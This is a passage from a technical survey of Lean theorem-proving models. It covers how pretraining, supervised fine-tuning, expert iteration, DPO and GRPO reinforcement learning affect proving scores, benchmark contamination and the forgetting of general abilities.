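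NanoProof's pretraining text includes mathematics in ordinary prose, and no published version of the model skips pretraining. Larger models also contributed to its practice problems, which are 96,967 statements from a collection of machine-translated informal problems. NanoProof therefore shows that a prover doesn't need a general base model, but leaves open whether it needs natural language.

BFS-Prover reaches 72.95% on miniF2F, compared with 50.8% for NanoProof. Both propose one tactic at a time, but BFS-Prover starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This pretrained start may not account for all of the 22-point difference, because BFS-Prover also has seven times as many parameters, different Lean data, and a different search method with a different budget.

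The difference in computation is far larger. Kripner and Straka estimate that one NanoProof run took about 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, including the final evaluation. For BFS-Prover they calculate a lower bound from the pretraining of its base model alone. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, or 2,000 times NanoProof's whole budget. The budgets that developers report for provers fine-tuned from such models don't include this compute.

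Leaving out the compute used to pretrain Qwen is reasonable when estimating how much compute it takes to build a prover today, since anyone can download the weights and many other projects use them. But it isn't reasonable when measuring what pretraining contributes, because it treats most of the relevant computation as free. Kripner and Straka acknowledge that NanoProof's own total has a smaller omission, the undisclosed compute used to translate its practice problems into Lean.

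More computation doesn't reliably produce a better prover. HyperTree Proof Search and ABEL, two earlier systems with the same general style of search as NanoProof, both scored lower than it on miniF2F, though HyperTree Proof Search used roughly 90 times as much computation and ABEL roughly 7 times as much.

### General models used as provers

Other researchers build a system around a general model without changing its weights. Without such a system, general models used to be poor at Lean. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) report in *APOLLO* that OpenAI's o3-mini proved 3.3% of the miniF2F test problems in one attempt and 24.6% in 32 attempts. Its successor, o4-mini, proved 7.0% in one attempt. The models' proofs often took a sensible approach but used Lean 3 syntax or contained trivial errors that stopped them from compiling.

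APOLLO repairs these proofs. It corrects common syntax mistakes, then replaces the steps that Lean rejects with `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. It tries Lean's automatic tactics on each gap and sends any that remain back to the model. This raised o3-mini's score to 40.2% and o4-mini's to 46.7%, with averages of 8 and 15 sampled proofs per problem, respectively. Some of the gain comes from the automatic tactics rather than the models.

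The same repairs raised the 8B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 only from 84.0% to 84.9% at a similar sampling budget, presumably because it had already learned most of what they supply through specialized training. This suggests that a fair amount of the gap between small general models and specialized provers comes from weaker command of Lean rather than weaker mathematical understanding. It can't explain the whole gap, since the general models still prove only about half as many problems even with the repairs.

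The difference disappears with a stronger model. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues built Delta Prover around the standard 05-06 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025). It proved 95.9% of the miniF2F test problems, including 85% of those from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Delta Prover starts by prompting Gemini for a complete proof, with instructions on Lean 4 syntax and descriptions of useful tactics. If Lean rejects the proof, the system returns it to Gemini with the error message for another attempt. Zhou and colleagues noticed that general models often produce the right mathematical step but not the exact name of the lemma, so the system also looks up likely candidates in Mathlib. When repeated repair fails, Gemini writes an informal plan and turns it into a formal outline with smaller problems to prove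 separately. If one of these is too hard, Gemini writes a new outline.

BFS-Prover-V2 combines a fine-tuned model that writes the tactics with a planner that keeps its original weights. Its 7B and 32B provers, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, score 82.4% and 86.1% on miniF2F by themselves, according to Kripner and Straka. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, the system reaches 95.1%.

The most recent results are on PutnamBench, which has 672 problems from the William Lowell Putnam competition for university students. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, proved 669 of them using Anthropic's Fable-5 without further training. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, solved 93 with their specialized 32B prover and 2,048 attempts per problem, which they present as the best result for an open model.

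Ganguly's system, EasyProver, lets Fable-5 start copies of itself to work on parts of a proof. Each copy has its own context and can start further copies, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 copies. A copy may make dozens of tool calls to prove a lemma and then return only the lemma, so the failed attempts don't fill the context of the instance that requested it. EasyProver proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. So did Numina-Lean-Agent, which its developers describe as a general agentic reasoning system.

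"Without further training" means only that the researchers didn't train Fable-5 or Gemini further. The models may already have trained on Lean, since public code contains it and a company may well include formal proofs in a general model's reinforcement learning without saying so. These results show that a high score no longer requires a separate prover-training stage, but not that a model can prove theorems in Lean after learning only from ordinary web text.

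Retention, though, depends on whether there is a separate fine-tuning stage. Delta Prover and EasyProver leave the model's weights unchanged, so Gemini and Fable-5 keep whatever knowledge of history or human psychology they already had. Skipping fine-tuning therefore avoids forgetting for someone who wants a prover that can also converse and use tools, but it doesn't help someone who wants a prover with little knowledge of people.

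### Contamination

A model's pretraining data may include the test problems, which is called contamination. The data might contain the formal statement, a complete Lean proof, or a solution in English. English solutions are particularly likely for competition problems, because people discuss these online for years. A general model that has memorized such a solution only has to translate it into Lean. The resulting proof is valid, but translating a known solution is a different and easier task than finding one.

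Contamination biases the comparison in favor of pretrained provers. A prover built on a general model has probably been trained on text from olympiad forums, whereas one trained from random weights on Mathlib alone can't have been. If the test problems are old, some of the apparent improvement in reasoning from pretraining may be memory of those specific problems. Ganguly and colleagues can't rule this out for their competition results, because Fable-5's training cutoff isn't public.

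One way to test whether a prover has memorized benchmark problems is to change them slightly. Leang and colleagues made MiniF2F-ALF, which contains two variants of each miniF2F test problem, created for example by generalizing the statement or changing its numbers. All five provers they tested did worse on the variants. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 88.1% to 83.6%, and the two sizes of Pythagoras-Prover lost about 3 and 5 points.

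Drops this small suggest that the provers weren't mainly reproducing memorized proofs of the exact test statements, but they are hard to interpret more precisely. A rewritten problem can be harder than the original, or even false, since Leang and colleagues checked that the statements were well formed, not that they were provable. Pythagoras-Prover had also trained on similarly rewritten problems, which gave it an advantage. And a model that has memorized the idea behind a solution could often apply it to the variant too, so the test detects only fairly literal recall.

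Testing on new problems avoids some of the risk of memorization. Han and colleagues tested their best model on 2,807 theorems added to Mathlib in the five weeks after they collected their data. It proved 37.1% of them, compared with 48.4% of their ordinary test set. A simple automatic search proved 21.8% of the new theorems and 9.9% of the old ones, so the new set wasn't harder in every respect. The researchers attribute their model's drop to unfamiliar definitions, which is a limitation of the model but not evidence of memorization.

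EasyProver's results are similar. It proved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which had less time to get into any training corpus than the older Putnam problems. It proved only 52.7% of 2,000 newly generated statements about programs, with a limit of half an hour each. Because those statements involve machine arithmetic and loops, we can't attribute the lower score to a lack of memorized solutions.

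### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

We can't isolate the contribution of pretraining from existing scores because too much else changes with it. When Polu and Sutskever increased the number of proof searches per theorem from 2 to 32, their final 700-million-parameter model's score rose from 42.9% to 56.5%, a larger gain than the best pretrained start had added. Other differences can also outweigh the size of the base model, since the 4B Pythagoras-Prover beats the 671B DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F, 86.1% to 82.4% at pass@32. Ganguly and colleagues didn't test Fable-5 with ordinary access to Lean but without EasyProver, so their results don't show how much the surrounding system contributed.

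For Pythagoras-Prover, Leang and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, which fills in masked parts of a proof instead of writing from left to right, on the same data as one of their ordinary 4B provers. It reached 63.3% on miniF2F, compared with 86.1% for the ordinary prover. They attribute part of the gap to the starting weights, because Qwen's developers had trained the ordinary model for much longer on left-to-right generation. But the diffusion model could also handle only half as much text during training, and it generates proofs differently, so the gap is weak evidence at best for the effect of the starting weights.

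A proper test of what pretraining adds would use one architecture, one size and one tokenizer, and vary only the text the model trains on before Lean. The models could start from random weights or from pretraining on general prose, code, mathematical prose, or general prose followed by mathematics, with the same number of tokens for each pretrained model. Each model would then get the same Lean data, the same number of practice attempts and the same search. The test problems should be newer than all the training text. Each start would need several runs, since the better starts differed by only a point or two in 2020.

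The experimenter would still have to choose what "the same amount of training" means. If every model gets the same Lean training, the pretrained ones have used more computation in total. The experimenter could instead give the unpretrained model extra practice on Lean problems, using the computation saved by skipping pretraining. Both versions are worth running, because the first measures how much an already available base model helps and the second tests whether pretraining was a good use of computation.

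This is practical at NanoProof's size. Its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four accelerators, and its data and code are public, so another group could replace the 10 billion tokens of mathematical text with general prose or remove them. The result might not carry over to a 32B prover, because the benefit of pretraining nearly doubled between GPT-f's two sizes. The group could also ask each model the same general-knowledge questions before and after its Lean training, to find out whether the starts that help most with proving also have the most general knowledge to lose.

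## Supervised fine-tuning on Lean and what it displaces

A base model first learns to produce Lean proofs reliably during supervised fine-tuning. Xin and colleagues report that in the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 family, this stage raised pass@128 by about two-thirds on miniF2F and doubled it on ProofNet. It is also the first stage of Lean training that can damage the model's other abilities. None of the examples contains an instruction to stop answering ordinary questions, so any damage must come from the training process itself.

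### How the loss favors one format

A training example consists of a prompt x, such as a Lean statement, and an answer y, such as a proof of it. SFT changes the model's weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

averaged over all examples. Here p_θ is the probability the model gives to the t-th token of the answer, based on the prompt and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 20% adds 1.61 to the loss, and one with a probability of 99% adds only 0.01. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *OptProver*, use the same loss for a stepwise prover, with the current goals as the prompt and a tactic as the answer.

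The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making one more likely makes the others less likely overall. Suppose a model can open its answer with Lean code, an English sentence or a tool call, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. It computes these probabilities by exponentiating a score for each option and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the training example opens with Lean code, a training step of size one raises the Lean score by 0.7 and lowers the scores for English and the tool call by 0.4 and 0.3. (Each change is the gap between the target, 100% or 0%, and the current probability.) The new probabilities are about 55%, 25% and 20%. The tool call has lost about a third of its probability, although the example didn't involve tools.

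Part of this change carries over to prompts that don't ask for Lean proofs, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If the training prompts are all Lean problems, the loss doesn't penalize this, because it averages only over those prompts. A model that writes Lean only when asked for a proof can then have the same loss as one that writes Lean whatever the prompt, and nothing in the training stops the prover from answering a request for a French translation with a Lean theorem. Adding examples that ask for something else, with answers to match, would give the two models different losses.

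Supervised fine-tuning on Lean preserves distinctions that appear in its own data. The DeepSeek provers learn from two kinds of prompt, one asking for reasoning and a proof and the other for the proof alone, each paired with a matching answer. A model that ignored the difference would have a higher loss. A prover may therefore turn its reasoning on or off when asked but still ignore an instruction to call a tool, if its fine-tuning data contained no such instructions.

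### Eight rounds from the same base

For the first Goedel-Prover, Lin and colleagues collected 1.78 million Lean statements. They produced 1.64 million by machine-translating informal problems and took the other 140,000 from Lean Workbook, an existing collection. DeepSeek's earlier prover attempted each statement 16 times, and if Lean accepted any of the attempts, the researchers kept one of the accepted proofs at random. These proofs started eight rounds of expert iteration.

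The prover never trained on many of the 1.78 million statements, because no round produced proofs of them. The training set grew from 93,000 proofs in the first round to about 1.05 million in the eighth, including 104,000 from Mathlib.

Every round restarted from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, so the final prover was fine-tuned on only the last round's 1.05 million examples, in one pass or possibly two. If each round had instead continued training the previous round's prover, the total would have been nearly 4 million examples, many of them repeats. The eighth training set was 11 times as large as the first, so the weights may still have moved further from the base in the eighth round than in the first.

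Restarting from the base model resets the weights, but the previous prover wrote most of the new training proofs in each round, so its proof patterns could carry over into the next one. Lin and colleagues observe that the finished prover relies heavily on powerful tactics such as `nlinarith` and `simp_all`, which do several steps of reasoning internally. They didn't test whether repeated rounds strengthened this reliance, but restarting would not have removed it from the training proofs.

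Fine-tuning takes a small part of the total compute. One pass over the training data took about 12 hours on four H100 processors. Generating new proof attempts for all the statements took six hours on 64 H100s, and checking them took another ten hours on 8,000 ordinary processors. Researchers studying forgetting could therefore reuse the published proofs and repeat only the fine-tuning, with a small fraction of the original compute. They could, for example, mix some general text into the training data.

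### Reasoning before and after the proof

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the large DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on a mixture of plain Lean proofs and proofs with reasoning. The plain proofs came from expert iteration, in which each round the prover retried problems it had not yet solved. The researchers had it write these proofs without a chain of thought because that made the rounds faster.

The large prover was trained on only hundreds of examples with natural-language reasoning. They came from problems that a 7B prover could not prove in one go, but had solved by proving every intermediate step in an informal plan from the DeepSeek-V3 chat model.

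The plain proofs, by contrast, trained the prover to answer a mathematical problem with code alone. These examples presumably far outnumbered those with reasoning, so SFT by itself could have made the prover much less likely to write prose. The separate prompts limit this effect, because the model can learn to restrict code-only answers to the plain-proof prompt. Reinforcement learning then gave it much more training with the reasoning prompt.

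According to Ren and colleagues, Kimina-Prover's developers worked in the opposite direction. They started with complete formal proofs and the matching informal ones, and had general reasoning models write the thoughts that might have led to the proof. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, wrote its plan before there was a formal proof. Reasoning written backwards is easy to produce for any theorem with a known proof, but it may leave out the wrong turns and corrections that a prover needs when it has no proof to work from. With either method, the prover continues to write English during SFT, but only English about mathematics, in the style of the general model that wrote the examples.

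DeepSeek's large prover was trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the first Goedel-Prover used 5 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, 10 to 20 times higher. A lower rate generally keeps a model closer to its starting weights, but how far the weights move also depends on the number of steps and the batch size, and the DeepSeek model is almost a hundred times larger. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that the DeepSeek model lost less of what it learned in pretraining.

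### A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's proofs

Lin and colleagues used three rounds of SFT data to train Goedel-Prover-V2. For the first, they had both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempt a large number of statements, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on the successful proofs. The Qwen models thus learned to write Lean the way DeepSeek's provers did, perhaps at the expense of some of their own habits.

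The researchers then added examples of self-correction, in which the prompt contains a failed proof and Lean's error messages, and the answer is a repaired proof. The large DeepSeek prover and the newly fine-tuned Qwen models both helped to produce these examples. Self-correction is the closest this training comes to a conversation, since the model has to read a response to its earlier output and act on it. Tool use still almost disappeared from the finished prover.

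For the third round, the model from the previous round attempted a new set of problems. Qwen3-32B wrote many of these, including easier versions of problems the prover had failed to solve and harder versions of ones it had solved. A separate model, whose training began with 50,000 translations and reasoning traces from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, translated them into Lean. The third round started from the second round's weights rather than Qwen3's, so its changes added to the earlier ones. Between rounds, Lin and colleagues averaged the weights with those of the base model, which would have reversed some of the change.

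The proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could teach the new prover lemma names and proof strategies that Qwen3 lacked. Claude contributed more indirectly, by training the translation model that determined the form of the prover's training problems. What Goedel-Prover-V2 learned after pretraining therefore includes material from at least three model families.

None of these recipes for the Goedel and DeepSeek provers lists ordinary conversation or web text among the SFT data. To prevent forgetting, researchers often mix in some of the old training data, a method called replay. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites work reporting that even a small fraction of pretraining data can help stabilize general abilities. These provers had no such examples to counteract the drift toward Lean, except for the mathematical English in their reasoning.

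### A small share of the training text

Fine-tuning uses very little text compared with pretraining. Chung and colleagues put the SFT data for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B at 1.79 million examples. The average length of an example is unknown, but 8,000 tokens is a reasonable assumption for a prover that writes long chains of thought. Rounding up to 1.8 million examples, one pass over the data is then

1,800,000 × 8,000 = 14.4 billion tokens.

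That is 0.04% of Qwen3's 36-trillion-token pretraining corpus. With an average of 2,000 tokens, the share would be 0.01%. With 30,000, the longest answer Lin and colleagues allowed in their standard tests, it would be only 0.15%. Several passes over the data would multiply these figures.

The first Goedel-Prover was probably fine-tuned on far fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues report that its proofs average 298 in length. If that is in tokens, a million such proofs come to about 0.3 billion tokens, and the estimate for Goedel-Prover-V2 is almost fifty times larger. Most of the difference comes from the chains of thought.

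These small shares are a poor measure of how much the model's behavior changes. If the Lean proofs had been mixed evenly into the pretraining data, each token of Lean would have come with 2,499 tokens of other text, and the model would have had to stay good at predicting all of it. During SFT, every example is about Lean, so the updates all favor similar kinds of answer, and there is no other text to correct them when they change how the model responds to a different request.

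Turning a base model into a chat model also takes little data. DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 chat model on 1.5 million examples, fewer than the 1.79 million used for Goedel-Prover-V2. If that is enough to teach a model to hold conversations, it is unsurprising that a similar number of Lean examples can make it stop holding them.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that much apparent forgetting comes from changes to the first few tokens of a response. If fine-tuning makes a model open nearly every answer with `theorem`, the model will almost certainly continue in Lean, because it predicts each token from the ones before it. Supplying the first words of an English answer can therefore reveal a suppressed ability.

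### Overwritten weights or the wrong task

The oldest explanation of forgetting is that new training overwrites what the model learned before. A network stores many abilities in the same weights, so changing those weights to improve its Lean proofs can damage other abilities that depend on them, much as editing a shared formula in a spreadsheet can break a calculation on another page.

A rival explanation is that the loss is suppression, caused by the model becoming worse at inferring which task the user wants. A language model has to infer from the prompt alone whether to converse, translate or prove a theorem. Fine-tuning on one task makes the model more likely to assume that task is wanted, whatever the prompt.

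Probability theory offers a simple picture of this, though a real model need not do the calculation explicitly. Suppose that after Lean training, a model starts out treating a proof as 10,000 times more likely than conversation to be the right response. A question about the French Revolution might favor conversation by a factor of 1,000, which leaves a proof ten times more likely, so the model writes Lean. If a longer prompt with several previous questions and answers favors conversation by a factor of a million, conversation becomes 100 times more likely, and the model answers normally, using knowledge of the French Revolution that it also had in the first case.

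*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), by Zheng and colleagues, supports a version of this second account. They trained models on one task after another and attributed much of the drop in performance on earlier tasks to a loss of "task alignment", their term for the connection between a model's abilities and a particular task. Learning a new task can undo that connection while leaving the ability intact. Training on some of the old task's data helps restore the connection.

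They also found that freezing the model's input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and its bottom layers, which process the text first, substantially reduced the loss. They froze three or six layers and trained the rest of the network on the new task. They attribute the improvement to the model reusing the old connection instead of replacing it.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* explains the success of freezing slightly differently, arguing that it protects the model's internal representations while the first few tokens of its responses adapt to the new task. On this account, the damage is shallow, so retraining only the output layers can repair it. The two papers agree that much of the loss is reversible but disagree on what the bottom layers contribute.

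The two accounts imply different losses in a Lean prover. If fine-tuning mainly makes the model misidentify the task, abilities such as chatting or calling tools could fail almost completely, then return quickly with a better prompt or a little retraining. If fine-tuning overwrites weights, losses should be more gradual, and relearning some facts wouldn't restore the rest. Both could happen in the same model, so a prover that recovers a behavior may still have lost factual knowledge.

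The experiments on freezing concern other sequences of tasks, so they don't show how well it would work for provers. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of Qwen3 on the same Lean proofs, one with its bottom layers frozen, and compare their proving, chat and factual knowledge. If freezing preserved chat without harming proving, that would suggest much of the usual loss is avoidable.

### Competition problems against Mathlib

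Researchers have measured trade-offs within formal mathematics, where they already have good tests. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of the first Goedel-Prover's sixth-round model, both from the same base. One used only the proofs from the previous round, and the other also used 104,000 proofs from Mathlib, which made up just under a fifth of its training data.

| Test | Without Mathlib | With Mathlib |
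|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| miniF2F | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| NuminaTest, 250 statements held out from the machine-translated problems | 59.2% | 58.8% |

The gain on ProofNet is about four problems out of 186, and the loss on miniF2F is about six out of 244. Both differences are small, and each comes from a single pair of models. But Lin and colleagues also compared many versions of the prover from different rounds and with different training settings, and the versions that did better on ProofNet tended to do worse on the other tests.

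They attribute this to the kind of mathematics involved. Mathlib and ProofNet mostly require simple manipulation of advanced concepts. A typical ProofNet problem is to prove that no order turns the complex numbers into an ordered field, and its Lean statement uses a definition from Mathlib. A typical miniF2F problem is to prove that 7 never divides 2ⁿ + 1, which requires more ingenuity but no concept beyond division.

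The comparison shows that the composition of the training data can shift a prover's ability between two kinds of mathematics in the same formal language. Neither model forgot anything, since neither had learned one kind before the other. Lin and colleagues kept Mathlib in the data from the sixth round onwards for breadth, despite the lower miniF2F score.

The gains from SFT on Goedel-Prover-V2 were also uneven. In tests by Chung and colleagues, Qwen3-32B proved 14.3% of miniF2F and 13.4% of ProofNet at pass@32 with a lemma search. After SFT, the prover reached 84.0% and 21.5% without the search. Training raised the success rate almost sixfold on miniF2F's competition problems but only about 1.6-fold on ProofNet's undergraduate problems.

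A prover's success can depend on how a statement is worded. Lin and colleagues gave the first Goedel-Prover two translations of a problem about an even function. The prover succeeded in 14 out of 16 attempts when the translation stated directly that f(−x) = f(x), but failed every time when the translation first defined a property called `IsEven` and then used it. On another problem, it did better with the second style.

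Training on both styles raised the miniF2F score slightly, to 57.6% from about 56% with either style alone. This suggests that varying the examples could modestly reduce overly narrow habits. These experiments don't test whether more varied Lean statements would also help a prover retain abilities outside Lean.

### Teaching a prover a new field

Li and colleagues tried to improve an existing prover, BFS-Prover-V2-7B, at optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function under given conditions. They first fine-tuned it on machine-formalized proofs from two textbooks, one on convex analysis and one on real analysis, with about 2,000 theorems and 43,000 proof steps in total. The prover got worse, even on OptBench, their own test of 400 optimization problems.

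The training made the model better at predicting the textbooks' tactics, which is what the loss measures, and the model proposed more of them. Lean accepted many of these tactics, but they often didn't bring the proof closer to completion. The prover has a limited search budget, so time spent on such steps leaves less for useful ones.

Li and colleagues used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the new proofs were to the original model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 3 means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. The convex analysis proofs averaged 3.2 and the real analysis proofs 2.9, compared with 2.6 for proofs from expert iteration. Removing examples with a perplexity of 5 or more reduced the damage slightly but didn't prevent it.

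To fix this, they had the prover search for its own proofs of Mathlib theorems and of almost 7,000 analysis and linear algebra problems that they had translated into Lean. They trained it on these proofs and the textbook material, then repeated the search with the improved prover. The prover's own proofs are already fairly likely under its current weights, so training on them changes those weights less. In the earlier example with three possible openings, the push on the correct token's score was one minus the token's probability. The push is therefore 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 0.9 for one with a probability of 10%.

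They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. DPO measures both changes in likelihood against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from drifting too far. Here, the better answer was a tactic that led to a complete proof, and the worse one was a tactic from the same point in the search that either caused an error or did not lead to a proof within the budget.

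Li and colleagues give an example of a tactic that Lean accepts even though the proof can't be completed from there. The goal is to prove that the sum of u log(u/v) − u + v is never negative, where u and v are positive. The tactic splits off the sum of the v terms, which is easy to prove nonnegative. But the remaining expression can be negative. With a single term and u = v = 1, for instance, it equals −1.

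The preference training also gives less weight to tokens to which the frozen copy assigned a low probability. Each token's weight is roughly τ divided by its perplexity, with a maximum of 1. At the best setting, τ = 1.08, a token with a probability of 90% has a weight of 0.97, and one with a probability of 10% has a weight of 0.11.

The comparison of the different versions on OptBench shows how much each part added.

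| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2-7B, before the new training | 13.25% | 32.00% |
| Expert iteration only | 28.75% | 50.00% |
| With ordinary DPO | 31.00% | 52.00% |
| With DPO that also penalizes valid but useless tactics | 36.25% | 53.50% |
| With DPO that gives unlikely tokens less weight | 36.25% | 54.25% |
| With both changes | 37.75% | 55.25% |

Expert iteration accounts for 18 of the 23 points gained at pass@32. The two changes to DPO matter more when the prover has only one search, in which case they together add almost 7 points over ordinary DPO. At pass@32, one change beats the other by three problems out of 400, too few to say which is better.

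On the older tests, the finished prover kept its miniF2F score at pass@32 and improved slightly at pass@1. On ProofNet, it solved 49 problems instead of 42 at pass@32 and 31 instead of 21 at pass@1. Li and colleagues conclude that it learned the new field without catastrophic forgetting, and the scores support this for formal mathematics.

They credit the weighting of unlikely tokens with reducing forgetting, but the evidence is weaker. The table compares the versions only on OptBench, and the before-and-after test on miniF2F covers only the finished prover, so the version with expert iteration alone might have kept its miniF2F score just as well. Their evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does harm also comes from OptBench. It shows that the prover became worse at searching for proofs in the new field, but not how much of its ability in competition mathematics it lost.

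## Reinforcement learning against Lean and averaging with the base model

Reinforcement learning against Lean usually comes after SFT. Because the prover learns from its own fresh attempts, this stage changes the weights differently from SFT and needn't do the same damage to the model's other abilities. Averaging the weights with those of an earlier model, as Lin and colleagues did for Goedel-Prover-V2, could undo some of that damage.

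### How GRPO works

The developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 both used forms of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in DeepSeekMath. For each theorem, the current model writes a group of proofs, and Lean checks them all. In the simplest version, proof i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. Its advantage measures how much better it did than the group as a whole:

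Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose the model writes 32 proofs and Lean accepts 4. The mean reward is 4/32 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each accepted proof an advantage of about +2.65 and each rejected one about −0.38. Some versions of GRPO skip the division, which leaves +0.875 and −0.125. Dividing gives more weight to theorems on which almost every attempt has the same result. If Lean accepts only 1 of 32 proofs, that proof's advantage is 5.57 with the division and 0.97 without it.

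If Lean accepts all 32 proofs or none of them, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

The next step changes the weights θ to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give an objective to maximize. Its main part, averaged over all tokens in the group, is

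min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the proof. Clipping removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round of updates. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the limits at 20% down and 28% up, so for a token that starts at 10%, the incentive stops at 8% or 12.8%.

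The last term penalizes drift from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. KL divergence measures how far the new model's predictions π_θ have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training encourages a false claim in the chain of thought if the final proof is valid, and discourages sound reasoning if the proof fails because of one misspelled lemma name. These errors partly average out over many attempts.

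Kim and Yun tried to assign credit more precisely. Lean reports which tactic in a failed proof caused the first error, so they gave one reward to the tactics before it and a different reward to that tactic and everything after it. Adding this to the training of STP-Lean, an existing prover, raised its miniF2F score from 55.9% to 57.1% at pass@32 and from 56.7% to 59.2% at pass@64. Its ProofNet score improved at pass@32 but not at pass@64. The training involved no natural-language reasoning, so it gave the model no practice in English.

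### Rewards and problem selection

In each iteration of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues sampled 256 problems and generated 32 proofs of each. They noticed that the final proofs often departed from the plan in the chain of thought, so early in training they added a consistency reward that penalized a proof for leaving out any planned lemma. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

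Goedel-Prover-V2 made only eight attempts per input. For half the inputs it had to write a complete proof, and for the other half it had to correct a failed one. Lin and colleagues made a single pass through about 46,000 inputs for the 8B model and 67,000 (64,000 according to an appendix) for the 32B model. That is roughly half a million attempts for the 32B model, less than a third of the number of SFT examples.

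| Prover | Attempts per problem | Reward | Problems used | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 32 | 1 or 0, with an early reward for keeping planned lemmas | hard but solvable by the fine-tuned model | not stated |
| Goedel-Prover, first version (experiment) | 16 | +8 or −8 | success rate above 0 and up to 50% | weak, with little effect |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 | Lean's verdict, with a penalty for overlong answers | success rate above 0 and up to 75% | none |
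| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | 24 | Lean's verdict, with a smaller reward for format | success rate of 12.5% to 50% | none |

The rewards of +8 and −8 in the second row produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

Lin and colleagues left out the drift penalty for Goedel-Prover-V2 to encourage exploration. With the first Goedel-Prover, they had tried three penalty strengths and no penalty, and found that the choice had no significant effect on training. A stronger penalty might have kept the prover closer to its reference model, but that model had already been through SFT. The penalty would therefore have protected only what remained after SFT, and only to the extent that it affected answers to Lean prompts.

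Developers still use much the same recipe. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) fine-tuned two existing small provers on 5,000 examples and then trained them with GRPO for 200 steps. One of them, a 4B version of Pythagoras-Prover, is itself recent. A new prover can therefore have gone through several rounds of Lean training since the last general model in its ancestry.

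### What the reward does to other abilities

Lean's verdict doesn't depend on a model's English or general knowledge, so the reward neither reinforces nor penalizes abilities the model doesn't use in its proof attempts. SFT, by contrast, lowers the probability of every alternative to the training example.

In the earlier example, a model opened with Lean code, English or a tool call with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and one SFT step changed their scores by +0.7, −0.4 and −0.3. In reinforcement learning without the division by the standard deviation, the average change in an opening's score is

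probability × (its success rate − the average success rate).

If all three openings lead to a valid proof 20% of the time, all three changes are zero on average. If there is no tool to answer the calls, attempts that open with one always fail. The average success rate then drops to 14%, and the average changes become +0.018 for Lean code, +0.024 for English and −0.042 for the tool call. The reward now makes tool calls less likely, though its effect is much smaller than that of the SFT step. The effect shrinks as tool calls become rarer, because the change is proportional to the opening's probability.

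Reinforcement learning works against a habit that interferes with proofs. It can also accidentally harm unrelated abilities without lowering the reward.

Reinforcement learning against Lean directly reinforces abilities that help with proofs. Ji and colleagues started from two 7B provers that couldn't use Lean's feedback in the middle of a chain of thought. They first fine-tuned them on a few thousand examples in which the model submits a proof to Lean, reads the result and revises its work. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the DeepSeek-based model called Lean on a growing share of problems, until it did so on almost all of them. It ended up scoring 2 points higher on miniF2F at pass@128 than the DeepSeek prover it started from. This shows that Lean training is compatible with one kind of tool use, but not that the model would call other tools, since the prompt asked for the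 calls to Lean.

Lin and colleagues also considered training Goedel-Prover-V2 with tool calls. They decided against it partly because following a tool-calling protocol through long Lean problems seemed too demanding for a model of its size. SFT may have added to the difficulty, since it had already removed most of the prover's tool use.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

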